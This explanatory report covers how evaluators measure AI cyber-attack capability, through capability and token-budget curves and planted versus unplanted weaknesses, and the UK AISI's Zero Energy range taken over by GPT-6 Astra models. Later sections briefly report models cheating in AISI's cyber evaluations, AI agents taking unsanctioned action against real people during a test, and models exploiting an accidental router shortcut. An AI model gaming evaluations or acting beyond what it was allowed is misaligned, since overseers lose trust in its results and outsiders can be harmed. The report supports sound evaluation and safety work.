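# Why a fixed hardest task can fail to show the limit of an AI model's abilities

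## What does it mean to find the limit of a model's ability?

Developers and governments test AI models to learn what the models can do, particularly where an ability could cause harm, such as breaking into computer networks. The evaluators who run these tests usually arrange tasks from easy to hard. The hardest is often a *ceiling task*, which they expect models to fail. If a model solves easier tasks but fails the ceiling task, the limit of its ability lies somewhere between them. If it solves the ceiling task every time, evaluators learn that it can do at least that much, but they have no harder task to test how much more it can do.

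In late 2026, two OpenAI models solved the hardest *cyber range* used by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, often before their release. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising or testing attacks, and this one was called Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two models solved it in every completed run, which is a *full score*. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI asked readers to treat the findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". A full score gives evaluators a *lower bound*, the least ability compatible with the results, but not an *upper bound*, the most ability compatible with them.

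### Ability, difficulty and the capability curve

Finding the limit of a model's ability, which the field also calls capability, requires a scale. *FrontierCyber*, a description of a test suite from the AI security company Irregular, defines a model's capability as the highest level of difficulty it can reach. This definition depends on how difficulty is measured, and evaluators have to measure it by something other than the failures of the model under test. Otherwise a hard task would simply be one that the model fails, and the claim that models fail hard tasks would be true by definition.

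In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI describes a set of self-contained hacking tasks and measures the difficulty of each by the time a human expert would need to complete it. Evaluators timed human experts on a little over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. AISI calls the measure inexact because models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly and easily complete others that people find hard.

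Once evaluators know how difficult each task is, they can draw a *capability curve*, which plots a model's success rate against task difficulty. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* describes the procedure. Evaluators sort the tasks into difficulty levels and run each task several times, because models perform inconsistently. They then plot the share of successful attempts at each level. The curve typically has an easy zone where the model nearly always succeeds, a middle zone where its success rate falls, and a hard zone where it almost never succeeds. Finding the limit of a model's ability means finding the middle zone, called the *bend*.

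The bend in the curve covers a range of difficulties, but people who use test results usually want one number. Irregular suggests choosing a success rate in advance, such as 10 per cent, and reporting the difficulty at which the curve crosses it. The company concedes that this loses information. Tests of people take a similar approach. OECD's *Reporting the results of the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills* sorts literacy, numeracy and problem-solving questions by difficulty and describes adults by proficiency level.

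### Five tasks, two models

Suppose an evaluator has five tasks, evenly spaced in difficulty, and lets a model attempt each one 20 times. The model solves the easiest task 20 times, the second 19 times, the third 12 times, the fourth twice, and the hardest never. A newer model then attempts each of the same tasks 20 times and solves them every time.

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 (ceiling task) |
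|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 100% | 95% | 60% | 10% | 0% |
| Newer model | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The older model's results show the bend, with successes starting to become less frequent at task 2 and rare by task 4. If the evaluator joins the points with straight lines, the curve crosses 80 per cent at a difficulty of about 2.4, 50 per cent at 3.2 and 10 per cent at 4. Which of these counts as the limit depends on how reliable the model has to be for its success to matter. A factory robot might need to succeed 99 per cent of the time, while 10 per cent may be enough for an attacker who can easily try again.

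The newer model's results form a flat line along the top of the chart. The line crosses no threshold, so the procedure shows only that the model's level is "at least 5". The bend could lie just past task 5, so that a sixth task would have halved the success rate, or it could lie at a difficulty of 20, and the model's row in the table would be the same either way. More attempts at task 5 would measure the success rate on that task more precisely but wouldn't show how the model would do on task 6.

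The evaluator also needs the tasks in the middle to locate the limit. With only tasks 1 and 5, the older model would have scored 100 and 0 per cent, and its bend could have been anywhere between those two tasks. A ceiling task alone is therefore a poor way to locate a model's limit, even when the model fails it.

Only six of AISI's timed tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12 hours. AISI reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six in every attempt, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them in every attempt. AISI concluded that its tasks were too short to determine how sharply either model's reliability would fall on longer work, and its estimates for both models have wide upper margins of error.

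### A bend is different from a plateau

Evaluators also look for a limit on a second curve, which is easy to confuse with the first. It plots a model's score against its *token budget*, a cap on the text the model can produce and reread in one attempt, counted in tokens, or fragments of words. The budget limits the model's effort much as a time limit does in an exam. Evaluators can keep the tasks fixed, raise the budget and watch the score climb. AISI's *More compute, more capability* calls this plot a "capability curve", but "budget curve" is a safer name because the two curves measure different things.

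A budget curve reaches a *plateau* when a larger budget no longer raises the score on those tasks. AISI points out that if the curve is still climbing when the test stops, the reported score is only a lower bound. A plateau below 100 per cent shows that something other than the budget is holding the model back. A plateau at 100 per cent is much less informative, because the model has solved every task and the curve would look the same whether the model's limit lay just above the hardest task or far above it.

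A small token budget can also create a bend that looks like the limit of a model's ability. AISI found that models need more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled person longer. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week's work billions. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and the success rate falls as difficulty increases, just as it would if the model had reached its limit. One of the institute's older ranges, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model AISI tested completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. For the strongest models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of task they complete 80 per cent of the time from roughly two hours to 14.

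AISI uses this effect deliberately. It caps its timed tasks at 2.5 million tokens because models otherwise succeed too often for it to calculate a limit. The bend that appears under the cap allows a fair comparison between models, but AISI acknowledges that it underestimates the most that any of them can do.

On cyber tasks, recent models benefit more from a bigger budget than earlier ones did. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the institute and Irregular compared models from before and during November 2025. Many earlier models stopped improving quickly because they lost track of their work or could not recover from mistakes. Recent ones made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allowed, and about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI cautions that the samples were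 large enough to show the effect but too small to establish the true success rates. On HealthBench, a medical test, AISI saw every model stop improving within its usual budget.

Budget is one part of *elicitation*, the work of getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, effort or further training. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports AISI's view that better supporting software, bigger budgets or a human guiding the model could have improved even the Zero Energy results. Weak elicitation makes a model look less able than it is. To treat a bend as the model's own limit, an evaluator needs some reason to think that more effort and better tools would not have moved it. A plateau on the budget curve is part of that reason.

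### Why evaluators want an upper bound

For many purposes a lower bound is enough. A company that wants a model to repair software only needs to know that the model can do it. Safety decisions are different because developers require certain safeguards when a model reaches a threshold of ability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous abilities, has a High and a Critical level for cybersecurity. A model counts as Critical if, for example, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

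One convincing success can show that a model has crossed such a threshold. To place a model below it, an evaluator has to make a claim about the model's maximum ability: that it could not cross the threshold even with a larger budget, better tools or different instructions. OpenAI assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, a predecessor of Astra, as High rather than Critical, which requires showing both that the model reaches High and that it could not reach Critical. For the then unreleased Astra, OpenAI wrote, based on preliminary results, that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level. It had evidence of strong performance but no upper bound below the Critical threshold.

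Overestimating and underestimating a model's maximum ability both cause problems. A developer that overestimates it may add safeguards the model doesn't need, which take effort to build and will turn away some legitimate security work. OpenAI's safeguards for Astra included training it to refuse forbidden hacking requests more firmly. In the company's own tests with prompts designed to get around its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, against 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. For accounts it judges to be higher risk, OpenAI applies stricter limits that also cover requests that are only potentially risky. A developer that underestimates the maximum releases a dangerous model with light protection. Testing with too small a token budget could be enough to cause that error. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time on 2 million tokens and might succeed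 30 per cent of the time on 50 million.

To look for this limit, evaluators use a *rule-out test*, a test whose failure they take as evidence that the model lacks a dangerous ability. That inference may not hold for other targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, but AISI saw the same model take over a hardened simulated network in every completed run. Both findings can be correct because the targets were different, but anyone who had read Irregular's finding as a general limit would have expected Astra to fail on AISI's network.

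### Why the evidence comes mostly from cyber security

Measuring a capability curve requires scoring many attempts at many tasks, and in cyber security a machine can do the scoring. In Irregular's test suite, the target holds a hidden string of characters, called a flag, which the model can obtain only by achieving the attack's objective. A model that produces the flag has succeeded, so nobody has to judge its work as they would an essay or a research plan. Being able to check the work also helps the models. AISI suggests that extra effort helps most where a model can test its own progress and recover from errors, so findings about budgets in cyber security may not carry over to fields where feedback is slow or vague.

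The other reason is that cyber tests have recently become *saturated*, meaning that the best models score so high that the tests no longer separate them. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Stanford's AI Index on evaluations "intended to be challenging for years" that become saturated within months. It also reports a claim by David Slater, co-founder of the security firm Armadin, that his company's AI agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Slater has a product to promote, but Irregular's figures also suggest saturation. On Irregular's single-skill tasks in simulated network attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 100. On tasks in finding and exploiting software flaws, they averaged 85 and 100. Astra could therefore lead by no more than 6 and 15 points on these tests, however much better it was. Only the tasks on evading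 detection, where the two models scored 51 and 52 per cent, left room for much higher scores.

Evaluators responded by building harder targets. Early cyber tests were mostly capture-the-flag exercises, short puzzles that each test one or two skills. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a speaker from the institute describes how the limitations of these exercises led it to use ranges, where a model has to complete a long series of steps. One such range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps. In many such tests, the designers deliberately put a flaw in the target, called a *planted weakness*, so they know that a solution exists and roughly what it requires. A *hardened target* is a system with strong defences and its known flaws removed. It resembles the systems that defenders most want to protect, and even strong models may fail against it. If the designers also plant no weakness in it, they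 can't use a known solution to work out how difficult it is. Irregular plants no flaws in its own suite, so it has to predict how hard each challenge will be and correct the prediction after models have tried it.

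## What do planted weaknesses tell an evaluator?

If the designers of a test plant a flaw in the target and check that it can be exploited, an evaluator knows that a model that fails has missed a solution that exists. Without a planted flaw, the model may have failed because the target had no exploitable flaw at all.

Designers who know a task's solution can estimate its difficulty in human hours by judging how long each part would take a skilled person. They can also use the solution to set checkpoints. A capture-the-flag exercise gives a pass or a fail, which makes gradual progress hard to see. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Mahmoud Ghanem explains that evaluators can break a task into checkpoints and score how many the model reaches. They can also use automatic graders to find common sticking points in the logs, which is useful when there are hundreds or thousands of runs. Checkpoints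 can show the difference between two models that both fail the whole task, such as one that never leaves the first machine and one that stops just short of the end.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's first two cyber ranges follow this design. In a statement on SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*, AISI credits SpecterOps, a security company, with designing and building them. The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that starts with learning what is on the network and ends with full control of it. Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical equipment. In both ranges, the model starts with access to the network. Ghanem says AISI assumes this because attackers have many ways to get in, and AISI wanted to study what a model could do afterwards.

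*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's first paper on the ranges, compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, from OpenAI's GPT-4o to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. None completed either range. On Cooling Tower, the most recent models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and no run got past the third. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first completions of The Last Ones, with a budget of 100 million tokens per run. The table combines results from both publications.

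| Model | Token budget | Average steps on The Last Ones | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 million | 1.7 of 32 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 million | 9.8 of 32 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 of 32 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 22 of 32 | 3 of 10 |

Because AISI tracked milestones, it could see the average score rise almost sixfold on the same budget over 18 months, even though no model before Mythos Preview completed a run. If AISI had counted only completed runs, all of those earlier models would have scored zero.

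Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower in April. It got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the range rather than the industrial part. In May, AISI tested a later version of the same model, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

The milestones are a less useful measure of how much of the work a model has done. The best single run in the first paper completed 22 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, or 69 per cent. AISI estimated that those steps would take a human expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole range, or 43 per cent. On average, each completed step would take the expert about 16 minutes, and each of the remaining ten about 48 minutes.

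Estimates of how long an expert would need are also uncertain. By April AISI had raised its estimate for the whole range from 14 hours to 20. The designers know what work is involved because they know the solution, but experts differ in how fast they do it.

### The arithmetic of partial credit

A model's completion rate can be used to estimate its success rate on each step. Suppose the 32 steps of The Last Ones are equally hard and independent, and a run ends at the first step the model fails. If the model succeeds at each step with probability p, it completes the range with probability p³². The April version of Mythos Preview completed 3 runs in 10. Setting p³² equal to 0.3 gives a success rate of about 96.3 per cent per step.

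The same assumptions predict how many steps an average run should complete. The chance of completing at least one step is p, the chance of completing at least two is p², and so on. Adding the chances from p through p³² gives an average of about 18 steps, while AISI observed an average of 22.

The difference comes from the runs that failed. Ten runs averaging 22 steps make 220 steps. The three complete runs account for 96, which leaves 124 for the other seven, or nearly 18 each. If all steps were equally hard, the failed runs should have stopped after about 12. They got further, as they would if the early steps were easy and the later ones hard.

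Ten runs are too few to prove that the steps are unequally hard. If the model's true completion rate were 46 per cent, equally hard steps would produce an average of 22 steps, and the model would still complete three or fewer runs in ten about a quarter of the time. Estimates of how long the steps take a human are better evidence, since they put the ten steps missing from the best early run at about three times the length of the others. The steps are also unlikely to be independent, because a model that has lost track of its work at one step will probably struggle at the next.

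Even so, the calculation shows why completions can rise so suddenly. A model that succeeds at each step 90 per cent of the time would finish a 32-step range only about 3 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it would finish 72 per cent of the time. On these assumptions, Mythos Preview's completion rate doubled to 6 in 10 with the newer checkpoint because its failure rate per step fell from about 3.7 to 1.6 per cent.

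Per-step success rates for one range don't carry over to another, because a step is the work between two milestones and the designers decide where the milestones go. The newer checkpoint's 3 completions in 10 on Cooling Tower imply a success rate of only 84 per cent per step, because that range has seven steps. If the designers had divided the same attack into 32 steps, the same three completions would have implied 96.3 per cent.

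Very different results can also have the same average. Ten runs that all stop at step 22 average 22 steps, and so do six complete runs and four that stop at step seven. In the first case, something blocks the model every time, and it has never shown that it can do the later steps. In the second, the model can carry out the whole attack, but unreliably. The second model is more worrying for a safety decision, and evaluators would miss the difference if they reported only the average.

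### Separating the search from the understanding

A known answer also lets evaluators remove part of a task to see whether that part stopped the model. To find a flaw in a large program, a model has to search for the right place and then understand what is wrong there. If it fails, either step could be the reason.

David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, took six software flaws in widely used systems such as Linux, all of which they could link to Anthropic's public accounts of what Mythos Preview had found. The flaws had occurred naturally, but each had a public fix, so the researchers knew the answers as well as if they had planted the flaws themselves. They removed most of the search by giving three other models the file or files that contained each flaw, along with tools for reading the code. The models had no internet access and could not see a description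 of the flaw or its fix. Each model made 18 attempts, three at each flaw. To succeed, it had to identify where the flaw was, what caused it, how an attacker could trigger it and what harm could follow.

GPT-5.5 succeeded in 5 of its 18 attempts, finding one flaw three times and another twice. A model listed as Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded once, and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, never succeeded. The Claude result may come from a different model, because the technical identifier in the paper is that of Claude Opus 4, a much older model from May 2025.

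Four of the six flaws were not found by any model, even when it was given the right file and assigned to look for them. One of the four was in a file of only 518 lines. Between them, the models submitted 53 suspected flaws, most of which were plausible problems elsewhere in the code. David and Gervais conclude that the models settled too early on a likely-looking candidate and failed to work out the specific rule that the code broke. The models still had to search within each file, and the longest had almost 4,500 lines, but an inability to find the right file can't explain these failures.

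The experiment shows less about what the models could do with more effort. Each stage of an attempt had a limit of 15 minutes, and three attempts are too few to detect a rare success. Anthropic had described a much larger search, in which many copies of the model worked in parallel and made repeated attempts. The researchers say their results don't refute Anthropic's claims, because the gap could come from the model, the budget, how the search was organised or human choices.

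A grader who scores against a known answer can also miss real discoveries. In one attempt, GPT-5.5 found a real flaw from the set of six while looking for a different one in the same file. The researchers counted the attempt as a failure but could record the discovery separately because they knew about both flaws. If a model reports a real flaw that nobody knows about, a grader who only checks for the expected answer will mark it wrong.

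### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

Evaluators want to use success on planted flaws to predict success on natural ones, an inference software testers have made since the 1970s. In 1970 the computer scientist Gerald Weinberg suggested hiding known errors in programs to motivate and assess the programmers looking for them. He took the idea from radar stations, which displayed artificial aircraft to keep operators alert. In 1972 Harlan Mills of IBM turned Weinberg's suggestion into a method, known as *error seeding*, for estimating how many errors a program still contained.

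Suppose a team plants 20 bugs in a program, and testers find 15 of them, or 75 per cent, along with 6 native bugs that were already there. If they also found 75 per cent of the native bugs, the program had 6 ÷ 0.75 = 8 of them, and 2 remain. In an exercise from Simon Fraser University's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, testers find 73 of 100 planted faults and 219 native ones, which suggests 300 native faults in total and 81 still to find.

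The estimate assumes that planted and native bugs are equally easy to find. If the testers in the first example had been only half as likely to find a native bug as a planted one, they would have caught 37.5 per cent of the native bugs. The program would then have had 16 native bugs, and 10 would remain instead of 2.

*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* describes a test of this assumption, probably the same experiment that Knight and Ammann (1985) reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of Simple Methods for Seeding Program Errors*. The researchers took 17 programs written independently to do the same job and made 408 versions of them, each with one planted error. They then measured how long each version ran before it failed. Overall, planted and native errors were about equally hard to locate. But errors of the same type varied widely in difficulty,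 and occasionally a planted error corrected a native one. The paper concludes that error seeding can still be useful if testers adjust the method to allow for these results.

The experiment gives some support to tests with many planted flaws, because differences between individual flaws can average out. It gives much less support to a cyber range built around a single route, because that route could be far easier or harder than the typical weakness in a real network, and there are no others to average it with. The experiment also measured how soon an error made a program fail, which may be a poor guide to how hard the error is for an attacker to notice and use.

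The final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a recent competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, used planted flaws on a larger scale. Seven teams built AI systems to find and repair flaws in software. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA’s $4M Cybersecurity Showdown*, the systems found 54 of the 70 planted flaws, or 77 per cent, up from 37 per cent in the semi-final a year earlier. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. Mills's method gives an estimate of 18 ÷ 0.77, or about 23 native flaws, of which the systems missed about 5. Nobody can check that estimate without a complete list of the native flaws.

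The 18 extra discoveries suggest that a cyber range may also contain an easier route than the one its designers planted, which they overlooked. If the planted route takes an expert 20 hours, the range requires at most about 20 hours of expert work, and possibly much less. A model that completes the range may have found a shortcut, so evaluators have to read its logs before concluding that it can do tasks that take an expert 20 hours.

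### What planting costs

A planted weakness also gives the model information that a real attacker lacks. A model that knows it is taking a test can reasonably assume that a way in exists, so it always has reason to continue. An attacker on a real network has to decide when to give up. Ghanem describes an attack on a corporate network as an open-ended search in which a chain of weaknesses may lead nowhere, and he criticises many training ranges for giving the player too few options. Designers can add false trails to make the search more realistic. David and Gervais instead suggest mixing in tasks that contain no known flaw. Their own experiment had no such tasks, so it could not measure how often the models would report a flaw in sound code.

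If the planted flaw is already public, the model may recognise it. Capture-the-flag competitors often publish their solutions, which can end up in a model's training data. The model may then succeed through memory instead of skill. AISI adapted public challenges anyway, because hundreds of people had already attempted them and their times gave a measure of difficulty. It also commissioned its own challenges, but had to recruit people to provide times for those. Similarly, the six flaws in the rediscovery study will become less useful for testing as newer models train on text that describes the fixes.

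The targets have also been easier to attack than many real ones. AISI says its early ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded from the runs Mythos Preview completed that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

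Planting a flaw and weakening the defences are separate design choices, because designers can plant a flaw in a strongly defended network too. But a planted route guarantees at least one gap in the defences, whereas the defenders of a real network try to leave none. AISI expected that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish between the strongest models, and it planned new ones with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. Help Net Security reports that AISI's Zero Energy range had no planted attack path, so it had no guaranteed gap.

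## What happened when a test network had no planted way in?

AISI built Zero Energy to see whether a model could find its own way through a well-defended company network. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the designers considered likely threats when they planned the network, had its security design reviewed, and did not intentionally include a route to the goal. In the results, published on 1 December 2026, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, never did.

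### The network and the goal

The range took five months to build, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber security authority, helped review its architecture. The simulated company does sensitive commercial research, and its network has three parts: corporate, management, and research and development. Help Net Security reports that each part is a separate Active Directory forest. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions, and a forest is its outermost boundary. An administrator in one forest has no automatic authority in another, so an attacker who takes over the corporate part still has to get into the research part.

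The network's defences include single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators' most sensitive work, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection software, which looks for malicious activity on each computer.

Each model started on a computer connected to the network but had no login details for the company's accounts. Its goal was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network. AISI told the models this goal but gave them no hints about how to reach it. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* explains that a run counted as a success only if the model recovered and supplied the main administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password.

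AISI ran the tests with the internet off and separately monitored what the models did. These precautions were reasonable because, as AISI disclosed earlier in 2026, AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test. Without the internet, the models also could not look up recent security research or ask another system for help.

AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, which draws on the same Guardian article, says AISI expected the defences to last at least a few months. Instead, the models got through the first time AISI tried them.

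Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports, citing another site's summary, that the NCSC's reviewers found no complete route to the goal. If so, they had some reason to think the network would be hard to attack, but failing to find a route is weak evidence that none exists.

### Results

AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, shortly before OpenAI launched it. The costs in the table are based on OpenAI's public prices for using the models.

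| Model | Released in 2026 | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A typical run took about three times as long. Several outlets put the five-hour figure in their headlines, such as *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

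GPT-6.2 Astra was cheaper than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, mainly because it finished sooner. Dividing the median cost by the median time gives roughly $11 an hour for GPT-6.2 Astra and $10 for GPT-6 Astra. This comparison is rough because the run with the median time may not be the run with the median cost.

GPT-6 Astra also had a twelfth run, which an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short. AISI left it out of the score, which is reasonable if the problem had nothing to do with how the run was going. If AISI had counted it as a failure, the model would have scored 11 out of 12, or 92 per cent.

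The full scores also depended on a large token budget. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. A cap of 50 million, a large budget in AISI's earlier work, would have cut off at least half of the runs unless the model had found a way to use fewer tokens. AISI could then have reported a success rate of 50 per cent or lower for the same model on the same network, which would have looked like a bend.

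### How the models found a way in

AISI's technical report describes a process that resembles research. The models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and combined what they learned from different systems. They built or repaired tools when they lacked suitable ones. Their work drew on cryptography, the inner workings of operating systems, and analysis of the rules computers follow to exchange messages. According to UNIAN, AISI said that GPT-6.2 Astra used experimental attack methods that no AI model had shown before.

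AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges and takes it as a sign of stronger autonomous problem-solving. The range may explain some of the change. On a network with a planted weakness, a model can succeed by recognising a familiar kind of flaw, so it has less need to experiment. An older model might also have experimented if its task had required it. But GPT-5.6 Sol faced Zero Energy and nothing it tried worked, so the difference between the ranges can't be the whole explanation.

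The results also bear on OpenAI's Critical level for cyber security, which the company had already assigned to both Astra models. A model can meet that level by attacking hardened targets with new methods when given only a broad goal, and Zero Energy came close to testing this. A model also meets it if it can find previously unknown flaws in many hardened, critical real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. Success on one simulated network can't establish that ability. CursDeGuvernare reports that AISI thinks the behaviour it observed supports OpenAI's classification.

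### The router error

AISI intended the models to begin outside the company's protected systems and take over its externally facing machines first. But an error in the settings of a router, a device that directs traffic between parts of a network, let the models connect to protected internal machines directly from their starting computer. They still had no login details. In a statement quoted by Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, AISI says the models had started from a position of "assumed compromise", as if an earlier attack had already got them inside.

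As intended, Zero Energy had no planted weakness, but its builders had introduced one by accident. Diario TI reports that AISI's own review missed the error. The NCSC's help with the architecture would not necessarily have caught it either, because a sound design can still be built with a wrong setting.

The error matters because it removed a stage of the task. If a model got past the external machines in half of its attempts and always reached the goal once inside, it would score 100 per cent on the network as AISI ran it and 50 per cent on the network as AISI designed it. If the same model could never get past the external machines, it would still score 100 per cent on the network as run, but zero on the network as designed. The Astra models' results are compatible with both cases, and also with the models passing the missing stage every time.

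The full score is therefore a lower bound on the models' abilities in the task as run. Both models could take control of the research systems when they started with access to the internal machines but no login details. The task as designed remains untested, and the recorded times and costs leave out any work the missing stage would have required.

The models might have managed the missing stage at least some of the time, because they found new ways to attack hardened internal services and the same approach may have worked on the external machines. But companies usually try to expose as few services as possible to outsiders, so the models would have had fewer services to attack. AISI can find out whether the external machines would have stopped the models only by running the test again without the error.

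AISI built Zero Energy to test a network whose designers had tried to close gaps like this one, so models that benefited from the error have not shown that they could have managed without it. The error may still have made the test more realistic, and the result is worth taking seriously as evidence about real networks, because they contain wrong settings too and capable attackers look for them. AISI's earlier ranges deliberately started models inside the network, and in Zero Energy the models still had to defeat the defences on the internal machines.

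AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve Zero Energy as designed. Because of the error, the models solved an easier version, so strictly speaking the prediction hasn't been tested. AISI still considers the result much earlier than it expected. CursDeGuvernare reports that cyber ability advanced faster in 2026 than AISI forecast, even though the institute kept raising its forecasts during the year. Before April, no publicly released model had completed The Last Ones, a considerably easier range.

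Models also find unintended routes in other tests of this kind. In July, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Using the router error wasn't necessarily cheating, because the models were told to get into the network and used a connection that the network allowed. But cheating and accidental shortcuts both let a model succeed without doing the work that evaluators meant to measure. When designers plant a route, they can compare each run with the intended solution. The evaluators had no intended solution for Zero Energy, so they had to work out from each run what the model had done and whether it counted.

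### Other differences from a real attack

Some of the test's other conditions probably made the models' work easier. The range ran automated endpoint protection, but it had no security team and no person or AI system responding to incidents, so a model could set off an alarm without anyone investigating it. On a real network, a 15-hour attack would give defenders time to react if they noticed it early enough. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on only about half of Irregular's tasks in evading detection, which suggests that an active security team could greatly reduce its success rate.

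AISI also turned off virtualization-based security, a group of Windows protections that keep sensitive information in a part of the computer that the rest of the system can't easily reach. One of them, Credential Guard, protects stored login secrets. The protections did not work well on the range because its computers were simulated inside other computers. Turning them off could have mattered because the goal of the test was to obtain a login secret, but the effect would depend on where and how the models obtained it.

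The systems also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, so the network was roughly two months behind when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If software companies had fixed relevant flaws in those months, a fully updated network would have been harder to attack. The NCSC advises organisations to fix vulnerabilities in internet-facing systems within hours.

Other differences could have made the task either easier or harder than a real attack. Zero Energy was small and ran entirely on the company's own equipment, whereas most organisations rely on cloud services for logins and security. A smaller network gives an attacker fewer machines to search, but also fewer places where someone could have made a mistake. Zero Energy had no real users to trick, and none of the old, neglected systems that accumulate in large organisations. According to UNIAN, the NCSC warned that the range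 was probably better defended than many real company networks. A model might therefore find some larger networks easier to attack, despite their complexity.

The goal was also narrow. Recovering one administrator's password hash would give an attacker extensive control, but a real attacker would usually want to use that control, for example to steal research or shut systems down without being stopped. AISI did not test those later stages or measure how much the models could help a human attacker, which may be a more likely form of misuse than an attack by a model alone.

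Finally, AISI disabled the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with cyber attacks, so that refusals wouldn't hide what the models could do. The results therefore don't show how the public versions would respond to the same request. OpenAI told reporters that the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra has stricter limits and that users need separate verification to use its cyber security functions.

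### A floor for which task?

The full score alone partly justifies AISI's description of its findings as a floor and not a ceiling. In a blog post quoted by Engadget, AISI also makes the stronger claim that the models can probably do more than the test showed, and gives "the novel behavior we observed" as its reason. If the models had only repeated a known attack, their success might not carry over to a network where that attack fails. But they worked out new methods through experiments, which gives AISI some reason to expect them to adapt to other defences.

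That argument supports the stronger claim but doesn't show how much more the models can do. A model could be good at experimenting and still fail against a network with one more layer of defence. Better elicitation could not have raised GPT-6.2 Astra's score, since the model already succeeded in every run. Any improvement would have appeared only in its speed, its cost or its success on a harder task.

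The floor also depends on the test conditions: the models had no safeguards, the network had no security team, and the router error created the starting position. A harder starting position or active defenders could lower the success rate. AISI's reading is sound for the test it ran, but the results don't support treating the floor as a minimum for attacks on hardened companies in general. AISI calls the findings evidence of substantial progress and says readers should interpret them with care.

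The NCSC draws a similar distinction. Peter Haigh, its deputy chief technology officer, called the result a significant step up. But in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, he warns against treating it as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, and says it provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK company networks on their own.

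Haigh's conclusion doesn't require an upper bound. If a model can take over a well-defended network, it can probably take over some less well-defended ones, and the NCSC regularly encounters security practices weaker than those on Zero Energy. The inference is weaker where a real network has protections that the range lacked, such as a security team or a correctly configured router. But Haigh's claim is about some share of networks, so it could be true even if most would resist the attack. He also expects such attacks to be detectable, which helps only if defenders respond in time.

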